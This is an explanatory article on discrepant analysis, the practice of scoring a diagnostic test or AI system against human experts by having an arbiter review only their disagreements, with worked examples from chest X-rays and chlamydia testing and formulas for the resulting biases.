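# Judging AI Against Human Experts by Resolving Their Disagreements: Biases and Corrections

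## How accuracy is measured when the truth is uncertain

Discrepant analysis is a way of scoring a test when nobody has a fully reliable list of the right answers. Two tests, or a test and a human expert, label the same cases. A third judge then reviews only the cases where the labels differ, and matching labels are all counted as correct. Laboratories that diagnose infections have used this method since the 1980s, and statisticians have criticised it since the 1990s. Researchers who compare AI systems with human experts now use it too.

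Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system reads chest X-rays better than its radiologist does. Both have read the same 1,000 images and marked each one yes or no for pneumonia. No perfect answer key exists. A panel of senior specialists would come closer to the truth than either of them, but the hospital can afford to have the panel read only the 150 images on which the AI and the radiologist disagree. Researchers have long argued about how much can be learned from such disagreements, mostly in the context of laboratory tests.

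### Terms

In medicine, the index test is the test under evaluation, here the AI, and the reference standard is the set of answers against which a study scores it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, so it can still be wrong. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses "gold standard" for a reference standard that never errs. Few such standards exist. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) points out that even biopsies and autopsies can be misleading.

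Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The test is positive for 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the test labels correctly, is 212 out of 220, or 96.4%. Accuracy is high here even though the test misses 7 of the 51 people with the condition, which is why medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity instead.

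All of these figures need a reference standard. If a manufacturer can only compare its test with another fallible test, the same calculations measure agreement, and the FDA asks the manufacturer to call the results positive and negative percent agreement. In the group of 220, the new test agrees with an older, imperfect test on 90.9% of the older test's positives and 97.2% of its negatives. Treating these figures as sensitivity and specificity would overstate the new test's sensitivity and understate its specificity.

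When an AI is compared with an expert, an agreed case is one on which the two give the same answer, and a disputed case is one on which they differ. A shared error is an agreed case on which both are wrong. The arbiter decides the disputed cases, and may be a panel, a senior doctor or another laboratory test.

### A table of 1,000 cases

Here is how the hospital's 1,000 images might divide if somebody knew the truth about every one of them.

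| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 750 | 100 | 850 |
| **AI wrong** | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The AI is right on 850 images and the expert on 800, so their true accuracies are 85% and 80%.

The hospital can't see this table. Before the panel meets, the hospital knows only that the two sets of labels match on 850 images and differ on 150. If the panel makes no mistakes, the hospital then learns that the AI was right on 100 of the 150 and the expert on 50. It still can't separate the 850 matches into the 750 images that both labelled correctly and the 100 that both got wrong. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the hospital can't distinguish a shared error from a shared correct answer. (With more than two possible answers, the AI and the expert can give different wrong answers, so some images that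 both got wrong will show up as disagreements.) Discrepant analysis counts both as correct on all 850, which gives apparent accuracies, the ones a study would report, of 95% for the AI and 90% for the expert.

Scoring the AI against the expert's labels, without a panel, gives 85% in this table, which is correct only by luck. The AI loses 100 points on the images where it was right and the expert was wrong, and gains 100 on the errors they share, but the two amounts need not be equal in general. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show algebraically that mistakes in the reference can raise or lower a test's apparent sensitivity, or cancel out. They cite a hypothetical case in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% would appear to have one of 67.1%.

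### Chlamydia and the culture test

Discrepant analysis became popular because of this sort of unfairness to good new tests. *Chlamydia trachomatis* is a common sexually transmitted bacterium that often causes no symptoms and can leave women infertile. The usual reference standard was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium in living cells over two or three days. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it does miss infections, partly because the bacteria can die on the way to the laboratory.

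In the 1990s manufacturers brought out tests that copy stretches of the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect. These tests need no live organisms and can turn positive on a single copy of the target. When they were scored against culture, any real infection that the new test caught and culture missed was recorded as a false positive. The more of these infections the new test found, the worse its specificity looked. Most evaluators responded with discrepant analysis, according to *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (Johnson, Newhall and colleagues, 2002), guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

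Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, trace the method back to at least 1984 and list its use for tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections. The first published concerns they know of came from Alula Hadgu in 1996. Alonzo and Pepe also reanalyze data from 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan, which show how much the results depend on the choice of answer key. The test being evaluated was an antigen test, which reacts to molecules of the bacterium and doesn't copy its DNA. The antigen test and culture agreed on 20 positives and 294 negatives and disagreed on the other 10 people.

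Measured against culture, the antigen test found 20 of 23 infections, a sensitivity of 87.0%. PCR, a DNA-copying test, was then used to resolve the 10 cases where the two disagreed. It matched the antigen test in five and culture in the other five, yet the antigen test's sensitivity rose to 24 out of 26, or 92.3%. Alonzo and Pepe then used the PCR results for everyone with a negative culture and counted a person as infected if either culture or PCR was positive. Of the 294 people who were negative on both culture and the antigen test, two were positive by PCR, and the antigen test's sensitivity fell to 24 out of 29, or 82.8%.

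These numbers are small, so a single patient changes the result by about three points. The last figure may also be wrong, since PCR makes mistakes too. Only two of its three extra infections came from cases where the tests had agreed. The third was a positive culture that had been counted as negative when PCR was used to settle disagreements. Still, the antigen test's measured sensitivity varied by almost ten points even though its 324 results stayed the same.

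Enthusiasts for the DNA tests were probably right about the tests, whatever the merits of their method. Johnson and colleagues report a comparison in women that used a positive PCR result as the standard, without discrepant analysis. The ligase chain reaction, another DNA-copying test, detected 85.5% of infections on cervical swabs, and culture detected 74.7%. But the commercial versions of the two DNA tests copy sequences from the same small ring of bacterial DNA, so they may well succeed and fail on the same patients, which would favour the ligase chain reaction over culture.

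Researchers have continued to use discrepant testing despite statisticians' objections. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021), for example, describes a new chlamydia test in Fiji that investigators evaluated this way. They ran a further laboratory test only when the new test and an established one disagreed, then accepted the result that two of the three tests gave. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) gives discrepant testing as an example of how a study introduces bias.

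### Three designs

The Fiji study sent all its disputes to an arbiter. For the hospital, this means the panel reads the 150 disputed images, and the 850 agreed images are taken as correct. An investigator can also send every dispute to an arbiter without changing the scores. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), investigators ran extra tests on disputed samples and published the results but didn't use them to recalculate the BIOFIRE panel's performance. This gives readers some information about why the two methods differed without assuming anything about the agreed cases.

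Other studies recheck only the index test's apparent errors. The investigator compares the AI's answers with an existing key and asks for a second opinion wherever they differ. If the key consists of the expert's own labels, the panel reviews the same 150 disputed images. The design becomes lopsided when the investigator retests only the apparent false positives, or only the apparent false negatives, as in versions that Hawkins and colleagues mention.

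The comparison also becomes lopsided when the answer key comes from a third party. Suppose the AI and the expert both sit an exam whose key contains a few mistakes, and an arbiter rechecks only the questions the AI was marked wrong on. The AI gets back the points it lost to those mistakes. The expert may have lost points on other questions, where the AI happened to match a wrong answer in the key, but the arbiter never sees those questions. The comparison then favours the AI, however good the arbiter is.

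The remaining design checks all the disputes and a random sample of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier, and the FDA describes it as acceptable when a reference standard is too costly to use on everyone. The hospital might have its panel read the 150 disputed images and 170 of the 850 agreed ones, or one in five. If the 850 include 100 shared errors, the sample should contain about 20. Multiplying by five recovers the missing 100, and therefore the true accuracies of 85% and 80%. This takes 320 panel readings instead of 1,000.

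The multiplication matters because the panel sees every disputed image but only a fifth of the agreed ones. An analyst who pooled the 320 readings as if they were an ordinary sample would get the wrong answer. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when a case's chance of being checked depends on the results of the tests under study.

### Where the views divide

Most statisticians who have written on discrepant analysis advise against it. Subtil and colleagues knew that literature, but when they derived the method's errors algebraically, they were surprised to find it preferable to other methods in some scenarios. Both positions can be reasonable because the size of the errors depends on conditions that differ between studies.

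One such fact is how common shared errors are. If the AI's mistakes were independent of the expert's, both would be wrong on about 3% of images (15% of 20%), or 30 out of 1,000. The hospital's table has 100, which amounts to assuming that the AI and the expert tend to fail on the same images. Subtil and colleagues give reasons why medical tests can share errors: two tests may rely on similar biology, or both may detect severe cases and miss mild ones. They also consider the opposite possibility, that each test detects patients the other misses. An AI trained on experts' labels could plausibly have learned some of the experts' mistakes, though how often that happens has to be measured.

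It also matters which people both tests get wrong. In the FDA's group of 220, the two tests agree on 211 people and are both wrong about 7 of them. Six of those 7 have the condition, so a study that treated every agreement as correct would miss 6 of the 51 people who have it, or more than a tenth.

The example has so far assumed that the hospital's panel, as arbiter, makes no mistakes, but real panels do. If the panel wrongly backs the expert on 30 of the 100 images where only the AI was right, the count changes from 100–50 in the AI's favour to 80–70 in the expert's. Random mistakes would mostly make the result less clear, but mistakes that favour one side are worse. Alonzo and Pepe single out the case where the arbiter errs in much the same way as the new test. According to the FDA, an arbiter's verdicts offer little or no usable information about the new test's performance unless the arbiter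 is itself a reference standard.

Finally, how much shared errors matter depends on what the study claims. They count equally against both parties, so they can't change who is ahead. The AI leads by 50 images out of 1,000, or five percentage points, whether the agreed cases contain no shared errors or several hundred. If the arbiter is sound, none of the statisticians' objections to the method undermine the claim that the AI was more accurate than the expert on these images, though they do undermine the claim that it is 95% accurate.

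The FDA's position is that a sound arbiter can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. That is a little too strict for overall accuracy on a fixed set of cases, since the gap of five points comes out correctly. It does hold for sensitivity and specificity, because nobody knows how many of the agreed cases truly have the condition. It also holds for ratios. On the disputed cases alone, the AI makes 50 errors and the expert makes 100, which could be reported as the AI halving the error rate. When the 100 errors they share are included, the AI makes 150 and the expert makes 200, a reduction of a quarter.

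## The case for judging only the disagreements

If the hospital scores its AI against the radiologist's labels, the radiologist gets 100% by definition and no AI can do better. A flawless AI would score 80%, because it would be marked wrong on the 200 images that the radiologist misread. Sending the disputed images to an arbiter is the obvious, cheap remedy, but published defences of the practice are rare. Subtil and colleagues cite one, Schachter's *In Defense of Discrepant Analysis* (2001), and seven papers that attack it.

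The best argument for the method is that the algebra behind the hospital's five-point lead holds for any set of yes/no cases, as long as the arbiter makes no mistakes.

### Why the agreed cases cancel

Take any set of *n* yes/no cases. Let *a* be the number that the AI and the expert both get right, *b* the number that only the AI gets right, *c* the number that only the expert gets right, and *e* the number that both get wrong. The AI's accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the expert's is (*a* + *c*)/*n*. Subtracting one from the other gives

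gap = (*a* + *b*)/*n* − (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

The cases that both got right drop out, and the shared errors never came in. With only two possible answers, the disputed cases number exactly *b* + *c*. Write *d* for the disagreement rate, (*b* + *c*)/*n*, and *w* for the AI's win share, *b*/(*b* + *c*). Then *b*/*n* equals *dw* and *c*/*n* equals *d*(1 − *w*), so

gap = *dw* − *d*(1 − *w*) = *d*(2*w* − 1)

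In the hospital's table, *d* is 0.15 and *w* is two-thirds, so the gap is 0.15 × 1/3, or five percentage points, as before. The hospital can count the disagreements without an arbiter and needs the panel only to find *w*.

The win share is hard to interpret without the disagreement rate. Suppose the AI and the radiologist kept the same accuracies but made their mistakes independently. They would then disagree on 290 images, and the AI would be right on 170, a win share of 58.6%. Its lead would be 0.29 × 0.172, which is again five points. Two hospitals could therefore report that their AIs won two-thirds and fewer than three-fifths of the disputes, even though both systems beat their radiologists by the same margin. If the AI won two-thirds of the disputes but disagreed with the radiologist on only 3% of images, its lead would be one point. The lead can never be larger than the disagreement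 rate, *d*, so a reader who knows *d* knows the AI's maximum possible lead before the arbiter reviews any images.

The formula also shows that an arbiter with limited time can estimate the gap more precisely by reading only disputed images. Suppose a backlog of 100,000 images has the hospital's rates, so 15,000 of them are disputed, and the arbiting panel can read only 150. If the hospital draws those 150 at random from the whole backlog, about 22 will be disputed, and the 95% margin of error on the gap will be about six points either way. If it draws all 150 at random from the disputed images, the margin shrinks to a little over two points. Random sampling from the whole backlog would need about 1,100 readings to do as well.

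### Telling a real lead from luck

Even statisticians who know the truth about every case ignore the agreed ones when they test whether a lead in accuracy could be luck. The standard tool for paired yes/no results is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the AI and the expert are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right in a disputed case. The test measures how surprising the actual split would be under that assumption, using the statistic (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of disputed cases that the AI and the expert got right.

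For a split of 100 to 50, the statistic is 16.7. Two equally accurate readers would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about once in 22,000 tries. For 170 to 120, the statistic is 8.6, and such a split would occur about once in 300 tries. The accuracy gap is five points in both cases, but the evidence for it is weaker in the second because the extra disputes add noise. The evidence from a small study can be much weaker. If 100 images yield 15 disputes and the AI wins 10, it wins two-thirds of them, as in the 100-to-50 split, but two equally accurate readers would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

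### Sensitivity and the missing denominator

The argument gets weaker when a study reports sensitivity. Here is one way the hospital's 1,000 images might divide between patients with and without pneumonia.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 100 | 650 |
| **Only AI right** | 60 | 40 |
| **Only expert right** | 20 | 30 |
| **Both wrong** | 80 | 20 |
| **Total** | 260 | 740 |

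After the panel has read the disputed images, the hospital knows the two middle rows of the table. The AI caught 60 cases of pneumonia that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist caught 20 that the AI missed. The AI is therefore more sensitive, and the difference in sensitivity is 40 divided by the number of patients who have pneumonia. In the table that number is 260, which makes the difference about 15 percentage points, but the hospital doesn't know that number. If there were 20 cases that both readers missed, instead of 80, then 200 patients would have pneumonia and the difference would be 20 points, but the results from the disputed images would be the same.

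Schatzkin and colleagues (1987) found a way to measure how much two tests differ, as well as which is better, without checking everyone. Their design applies the reference procedure to every person who tests positive on either test. The hospital would therefore check the 150 disputed images and the 120 that both readers called positive, of which 100 really show pneumonia. The AI then has 160 confirmed detections and the radiologist 120. Each sensitivity is the number of confirmed detections divided by the same unknown number of pneumonia cases. That number cancels in the ratio, so the AI's sensitivity is 1.33 times the radiologist's. By the same reasoning, the AI's 50 false alarms and the radiologist's 60 make the AI's false-positive rate five-sixths of the radiologist's. McNemar's test applies here too.

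This takes 270 readings and skips the 730 images that both readers called clear. The reduction is far larger in screening, where most people test negative, and this may be the only acceptable design if the definitive test is a biopsy. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* adapts its formulae to studies where investigators can establish the truth only for people with at least one positive result, because the definitive test is invasive. Its worked example compares a modified Pap test with the conventional one for cervical cancer screening. These designs check the shared positives, which discrepant analysis assumes are right.

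### More than two possible answers

The proof also assumes there are only two possible answers. Suppose the AI and the radiologist choose among ten diagnoses and disagree on 150 images out of 1,000. The AI is right on 60 of these, the radiologist on 30, and neither on the other 60. The true gap in accuracy is 30 images, or three percentage points. To find it, the panel must be able to answer "neither". The formula becomes *d* times the difference between the two win shares, which no longer add up to one.

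A panel that must always pick a winner has to credit each of those 60 images to either the AI or the radiologist. If it splits them evenly, the gap stays the same, but both accuracies are overstated. If it gives 45 to the AI and 15 to the radiologist, perhaps because the AI's wrong answers sound more plausible, the count becomes 105 to 45 in the AI's favor and the apparent gap doubles to six points.

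### How far off the accuracy figures are

Defenders of discrepant analysis in the 1990s wanted to report a sensitivity and a specificity for the new test, not just a ranking. In February 1998 the FDA convened a joint meeting of four of its device panels for advice on collecting, analysing and resolving discrepant results. In the same month Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the errors from discrepant analysis with the errors from trusting the old reference. They considered a DNA-copying test for chlamydia, with culture as the reference, where the laboratory retests only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. The bias in specificity was small, and generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate, however, depended critically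 on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

In an invented example, 500 out of 10,000 people have chlamydia. The new test finds 450 of them and never gives a false positive. Culture finds 350, and the two tests miss people independently, so 135 infected people are positive on the new test and negative on culture. If culture is the reference standard, those 135 count as false positives and the new test's specificity appears to be 98.6%. An error-free retest confirms that all 135 are infected, which corrects the estimate to the true value of 100%.

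The retest also raises the number of known infections to 485, since both tests missed the other 15. The new test found 450 of the 485, so its sensitivity looks like 92.8%, against a true 90%. If culture also gives false positives in just 1% of the 9,500 uninfected people, that adds 95 people. The new test is negative for all of them, so nobody retests them, and they are counted as infections it missed. Its apparent sensitivity drops to 450 out of 580, or 77.6%. Lowering culture's specificity by one point changes the result by 15 points because 95 false positives are a large number compared with 485 infections. With 15 false-positive cultures, the two errors would cancel and the estimate would be exactly 90%. Green and colleagues describe the sensitivity estimates as subject to competing biases that the method doesn't fully take into account.

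Retesting both kinds of disagreement would catch those 95 people, as long as the second test was sound. Subtil and colleagues compared this two-sided version with other ways of working without a perfect reference. Their main example uses values drawn from studies of chlamydia, tuberculosis and pneumonia. The new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, while two older tests each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. One person in ten has the disease, and all the tests err independently. With these values, their formulas give the following results.

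| Rule for deciding who has the disease | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One older test | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Either older test positive | 49.1% | 88.5% |
| Both older tests positive | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 93.8% | 89.5% |

Discrepant analysis comes closest to 90% in both columns, even though its arbiter misses 40% of infections, as many as the test it is correcting. When Subtil and colleagues varied the quality of the first older test and the prevalence, discrepant analysis overstated sensitivity by about two to five points but remained the best of the four methods except in some limited cases.

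The result depends heavily on the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. In the example, the new test and the first older test miss the same 4% of infected people. When Subtil and colleagues varied that share, discrepant analysis gave the best estimate of sensitivity only when the share was below about 0.8%, meaning that each test caught nearly everyone the other missed. Above about 6%, requiring both older tests to be positive did better. In between, a statistical model that infers disease status from all three results came closest.

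They also note that discrepant analysis overestimates more often than the alternative methods do, which is the more dangerous error in medicine. They suggest that it might suit fields where overestimation is less alarming, but it is not clear that this includes hospitals deciding whether to trust an AI's readings.

### A second human as tiebreaker

When the arbiter is a third yes/no test, discrepant analysis amounts to a majority vote among three tests, including the one being evaluated. This is an odd way to evaluate a test, but it can be a sensible way to make a decision. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for that purpose. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

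If everyone errs independently, a person who is right with probability *p* and an AI that is right with probability *q* give the tree an accuracy of

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

With the hospital's figures of 80% and 85%, that comes to 91.2%, and each case takes 1.29 people on average. A majority vote among three people, with the third called in only when the first two differ, would reach 89.6% and take an average of 2.32 people per case.

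Berger and colleagues then tried the tree on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It beat a three-person majority vote in all six, by 2.3 points (rearrest) to 10.4 points (skin cancer in magnified images), and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even beat crowds of 15 people, but it did worse than the AI alone in every dataset.

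The win share explains how that can happen. The tree and the AI give the same answer whenever the AI and the first person agree, so the tree does better only if the tiebreaker is right on a larger share of the disputed cases than the AI is. In the hospital's original table, the AI is right on two-thirds of them. A second radiologist who reads 80% of all images correctly may well get fewer than two-thirds of these right, particularly if radiologists tend to misread the same images. In five of the six datasets, people's decisions did resemble one another's more than they resembled the AI's. As AI systems improve relative to people, the tiebreaker will have to be right on a larger share of the disputed cases for the tree to do better.

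The tree looks better when compared with the usual arrangement, in which an AI gives advice and a person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own view took it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers who had seen no advice sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. Tiebreakers were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They rejected its wrong answers in only 47% of disputes, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The tree was still more accurate because the AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

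The tree's weak point is that it depends on the tiebreaker's skill. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51.1% of the time. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break the ties, since only a minority of cases need a tiebreaker.

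Even so, tiebreakers' verdicts are not a good way to measure accuracy. Across the ten datasets, the AI and the first person disagreed in about a third of cases. Disputes where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases and disputes where it was wrong made up 13%, so its true lead over an unaided person was about eight points. Combining those figures with the tiebreakers' record shows that the tiebreakers were right on only about 62% of disputes.

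A study with no answer key that treated every agreement as correct and these tiebreakers' verdicts as the truth would have put the AI's accuracy at about 88% instead of 77%. Its estimate of the AI's lead, nearly ten points, would have been close to the true lead only because the tiebreakers' mistakes roughly offset each other. They wrongly ruled against the AI in about 6% of all cases and wrongly ruled for it in about 7%. Berger and colleagues could tell the tree worked because they scored its decisions against answers that didn't come from the tiebreakers.

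## The case that judging only the disagreements inflates accuracy

In the ten datasets with human tiebreakers, judging only the disagreements would have made the AI look 88% accurate instead of 77%. Most of that gap comes from the cases, about 10% of the total, in which the AI and the first person gave the same wrong answer. No tiebreaker saw these cases, and treating every agreement as correct would have credited the AI with all of them. Critics of discrepant analysis worry mostly about these shared errors.

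### Where the extra points come from

In the notation of the gap formula, the AI's true accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n*, where *a* counts the cases that both sides get right and *b* those that only the AI gets right. An investigator who checks only the disputes can't tell *a* from the shared errors, *e*, so the AI gets credit for both. If the arbiter makes no mistakes,

apparent accuracy = (*a* + *e* + *b*)/*n* = true accuracy + *e*/*n*

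The expert's accuracy rises by the same *e*/*n*. In the hospital's table, *e*/*n* is 100/1,000, so 85% and 80% become 95% and 90%.

That sum leaves out only the *c* cases that the expert alone gets right, so the AI's apparent accuracy also equals 1 − *c*/*n*. The AI is therefore marked wrong only on images that the expert read correctly. Suppose the developers improve the AI so that it gets 50 of the 100 shared errors right. Its true accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but its apparent accuracy stays at 95%. The radiologist's apparent accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, although the radiologist's answers haven't changed. The ten-point gap between them is still correct. An AI that simply copied the radiologist would produce no disputes and score 100%, with a true accuracy of 80%.

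If the arbiter makes mistakes, the inflation equals the shared errors, plus the disputes wrongly decided for the AI, minus the disputes wrongly decided against it. The AI's apparent accuracy can fall below its true accuracy only if the disputes wrongly decided against it outnumber the shared errors and the disputes wrongly decided for it combined. The hospital's panel would have to reject the AI's answer on all 100 images where only the AI was right just to bring the figure down to the true 85%.

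### Misses that drop out of the count

Sensitivity works differently, because an infection that both tests miss disappears from the list of infected people.

Suppose 100 people have an infection and a new test finds 80 of them, a true sensitivity of 80%. An older test finds 70 and never gives a false alarm. If the tests miss people independently, the older test finds 56 of the 80 that the new test found and 14 of the 20 that it missed. Both tests miss the other six.

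A perfect arbiter confirms the 24 infections that only the new test found and the 14 that only the older test found. With the 56 that both found, the laboratory now knows of 94 infections. The new test found 80 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 85.1%.

If the laboratory had skipped the arbiter and scored the new test against the older one, it would have got the right answer. The new test found 56 of the 70 infections that the older test found, or 80%. It also found 24 of the 30 that the older test missed, the same 80% as in the whole group. Resolving the disputes adds those 24 to the list of infections but leaves out the 6 that both tests missed.

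The result depends on whether the two tests tend to miss the same people or different ones. Here the new test always finds 80 infections and the older test always finds 70, and only the overlap varies.

| Infections both tests miss | Sensitivity against the older test alone | Sensitivity after a perfect arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/70 = 71.4% | 80/100 = 80.0% |
| 6 (independent errors) | 56/70 = 80.0% | 80/94 = 85.1% |
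| 15 | 65/70 = 92.9% | 80/85 = 94.1% |

If no infection escapes both tests, discrepant analysis is exactly right, while judging the new test against the older one alone makes it look much worse than it is. If 15 infections escape both tests, the two methods each overstate the new test's sensitivity by more than 12 points, and discrepant analysis is slightly worse. With a perfect arbiter and no shared false alarms, the apparent sensitivity under discrepant analysis is the true sensitivity divided by the share of infections that at least one test finds.

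The formula can inflate the scores of the tests that made the method popular. If a new test finds every infection the older test finds and more, comparing the two can't reveal any infections the new test missed. The new test then scores 100%, no matter how many infections both tests miss.

### The formula for a fallible arbiter

Subtil and colleagues derive the general result for three tests that all make mistakes. The share of people who are infected is *p*. The sensitivities of the new test, the older test and the arbiter are *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, and their false-positive rates (one minus specificity) are *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃. If the tests err independently, people enter the laboratory's list of infections in three ways.

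Both tests are positive:
*A* = *p s*₁ *s*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁ *f*₂

Only the new test is positive, and the arbiter backs it:
*B* = *p s*₁ (1 − *s*₂) *s*₃ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁ (1 − *f*₂) *f*₃

Only the older test is positive, and the arbiter backs it:
*C* = *p* (1 − *s*₁) *s*₂ *s*₃ + (1 − *p*) (1 − *f*₁) *f*₂ *f*₃

In each line the first term covers people who really are infected and the second covers people who aren't. The new test was positive in *A* and *B*, so

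apparent sensitivity = (*A* + *B*)/(*A* + *B* + *C*)

In Subtil and colleagues' main example, a new test finds 90% of infections and two older tests each find 60%, yet discrepant analysis gave the new test an apparent sensitivity of 93.8%. Applied to 10,000 people, 1,000 of them infected, the formula shows that discrepant analysis lists 900 as infected, of whom only 792 have the infection. The new test missed 100 infected people. The analysis does not count 40 of them because the older test missed them too, or another 24 because the arbiter wrongly confirms the new test's negative result. It therefore counts 36 real misses, plus about 20 healthy people whom the older test and the arbiter both call infected.

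So a weak arbiter can hide misses too, even when it isn't biased toward the new test. It also rejects 144 of the new test's correct detections, which then count as false alarms. This is partly why the apparent specificity in this example is 89.5%, slightly below the true 90%.

Subtil and colleagues add two covariances to allow for tests that fail together. The first, ξ, is the share of infected people on whom both tests are positive, minus the share that independence would predict. The second, ε, is the same quantity for uninfected people. *A* rises by *p*ξ + (1 − *p*)ε, while *B* and *C* each fall by *p s*₃ξ + (1 − *p*)*f*₃ε. In the 100-patient example, going from 6 shared misses to 15 raises the share of infected people detected by both tests from 56% to 65%, so ξ is 0.09. In the 10,000-person example, going from 40 shared misses to 80 (a ξ of 0.04) raises the apparent sensitivity from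 93.8% to 96.4%.

### A coin as the arbiter

The FDA points out in its 2003 draft guidance that resolving disagreements by flipping a coin would improve the apparent agreement. So if the new test's scores go up after an investigator resolves them, the increase does not by itself show that the new test was right.

Suppose the 100-patient example also includes 900 uninfected people and neither test ever gives a false alarm. The tests disagree about 38 infected people, 24 found only by the new test and 14 found only by the older one. If coin tosses settle these disagreements and confirm exactly half the infections in each group, they confirm 12 of the 24 and 7 of the 14. The laboratory's list then has 75 infections, and the new test found 68 of them.

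| How the disputes are settled | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No arbiter, older test taken as correct | 80.0% | 97.4% |
| Coin | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Arbiter that always answers "not infected" | 100% | 97.5% |
| Perfect arbiter | 85.1% | 100% |
| Truth | 80.0% | 100% |

The coin raises both scores and gives the new test a higher sensitivity than the perfect arbiter does. An arbiter that rejects every disputed infection raises sensitivity even further, because the only infections left on the list are those the new test found.

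Accuracy behaves similarly. The hospital's AI scores 85% against the radiologist's labels. If a coin flip decides each of the 150 disputed images, the AI and the radiologist both have an expected score of 92.5%. The AI's expected score is 7.5 points higher than before, even though the coin flips erase its real lead over the radiologist.

### Never lower, usually too high

Resolving disputes never lowers the new test's score, no matter how good or bad the arbiter is. If the arbiter confirms an infection that only the new test found, the new test gains a detection. If the arbiter overturns a positive from the older test, the new test has one fewer miss. If the arbiter sides with the older test, nothing changes. The same reasoning applies to specificity.

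The other claim, that the resolved score is above the truth, is usually but not always correct. Hawkins and colleagues explain why by sorting the older test's errors into four kinds: missed infections and false alarms, each either shared by the new test or not. A good arbiter who sees every dispute corrects the errors that the new test doesn't share. The shared errors remain, and before resolution they may have been offsetting the ones that the arbiter removed. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either the resolved or the unresolved figure may be closer to the truth.

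The FDA's group of 220 patients shows both outcomes. The new test and the older one disagree on nine patients, and a perfect arbiter finds the new test correct on eight of them. Revising the table accordingly raises agreement from 211 patients (95.9%) to 219 (99.5%). The calculations people commonly make from such a table look like this.

| | Against the older test | After resolution | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
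| **Sensitivity** | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| **Specificity** | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Resolving the disagreements brings specificity closer to its true value, but it increases the overestimate of sensitivity from more than four points to more than eleven. The revised table shows one missed infection when there were actually seven.

If the arbiter is perfect and reviews both kinds of disagreement, the resolved figures can't be lower than the true ones. Infections that both tests miss are left out of the count of infections, and healthy people whom both tests flag are counted as detected infections, so both errors raise sensitivity. If the arbiter is fallible, the figures can be too low. When only 1% of people are infected in Subtil and colleagues' example, the formula gives a sensitivity of 86.9% instead of 90%. There are so many healthy people at that rate that most of the new test's apparent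 misses are healthy people whom both the older test and the arbiter wrongly called infected.

Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also found that the bias is usually positive, and that its size and direction depend predictably on the sensitivity and specificity of all three tests. They found that the share of abnormal specimens affects the bias too, particularly for sensitivity and for positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) when abnormal specimens are rare.

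In principle, an investigator could predict the bias and subtract it. But that requires knowing the new test's true accuracy, which is the quantity the study is meant to measure, and having some idea of how often the tests are wrong on the same cases.

### A reference that depends on the new test

Alula Hadgu called discrepant analysis "biased" and "unscientific" in the title of a 1999 paper. William Miller had subtitled a 1998 paper in the same journal "When two wrongs don't make a right". According to Subtil and colleagues, critics call the method unscientific because the new test helps to determine who counts as infected. Methodologists call the resulting error incorporation bias.

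If the older test and the arbiter would agree on whether a patient is infected, the laboratory records their shared answer, whatever the new test finds. If they would disagree, the laboratory records the new test's result as the patient's status, so the new test is always scored as correct. The laboratory can therefore mark the new test wrong only when both of the other tests contradict it.

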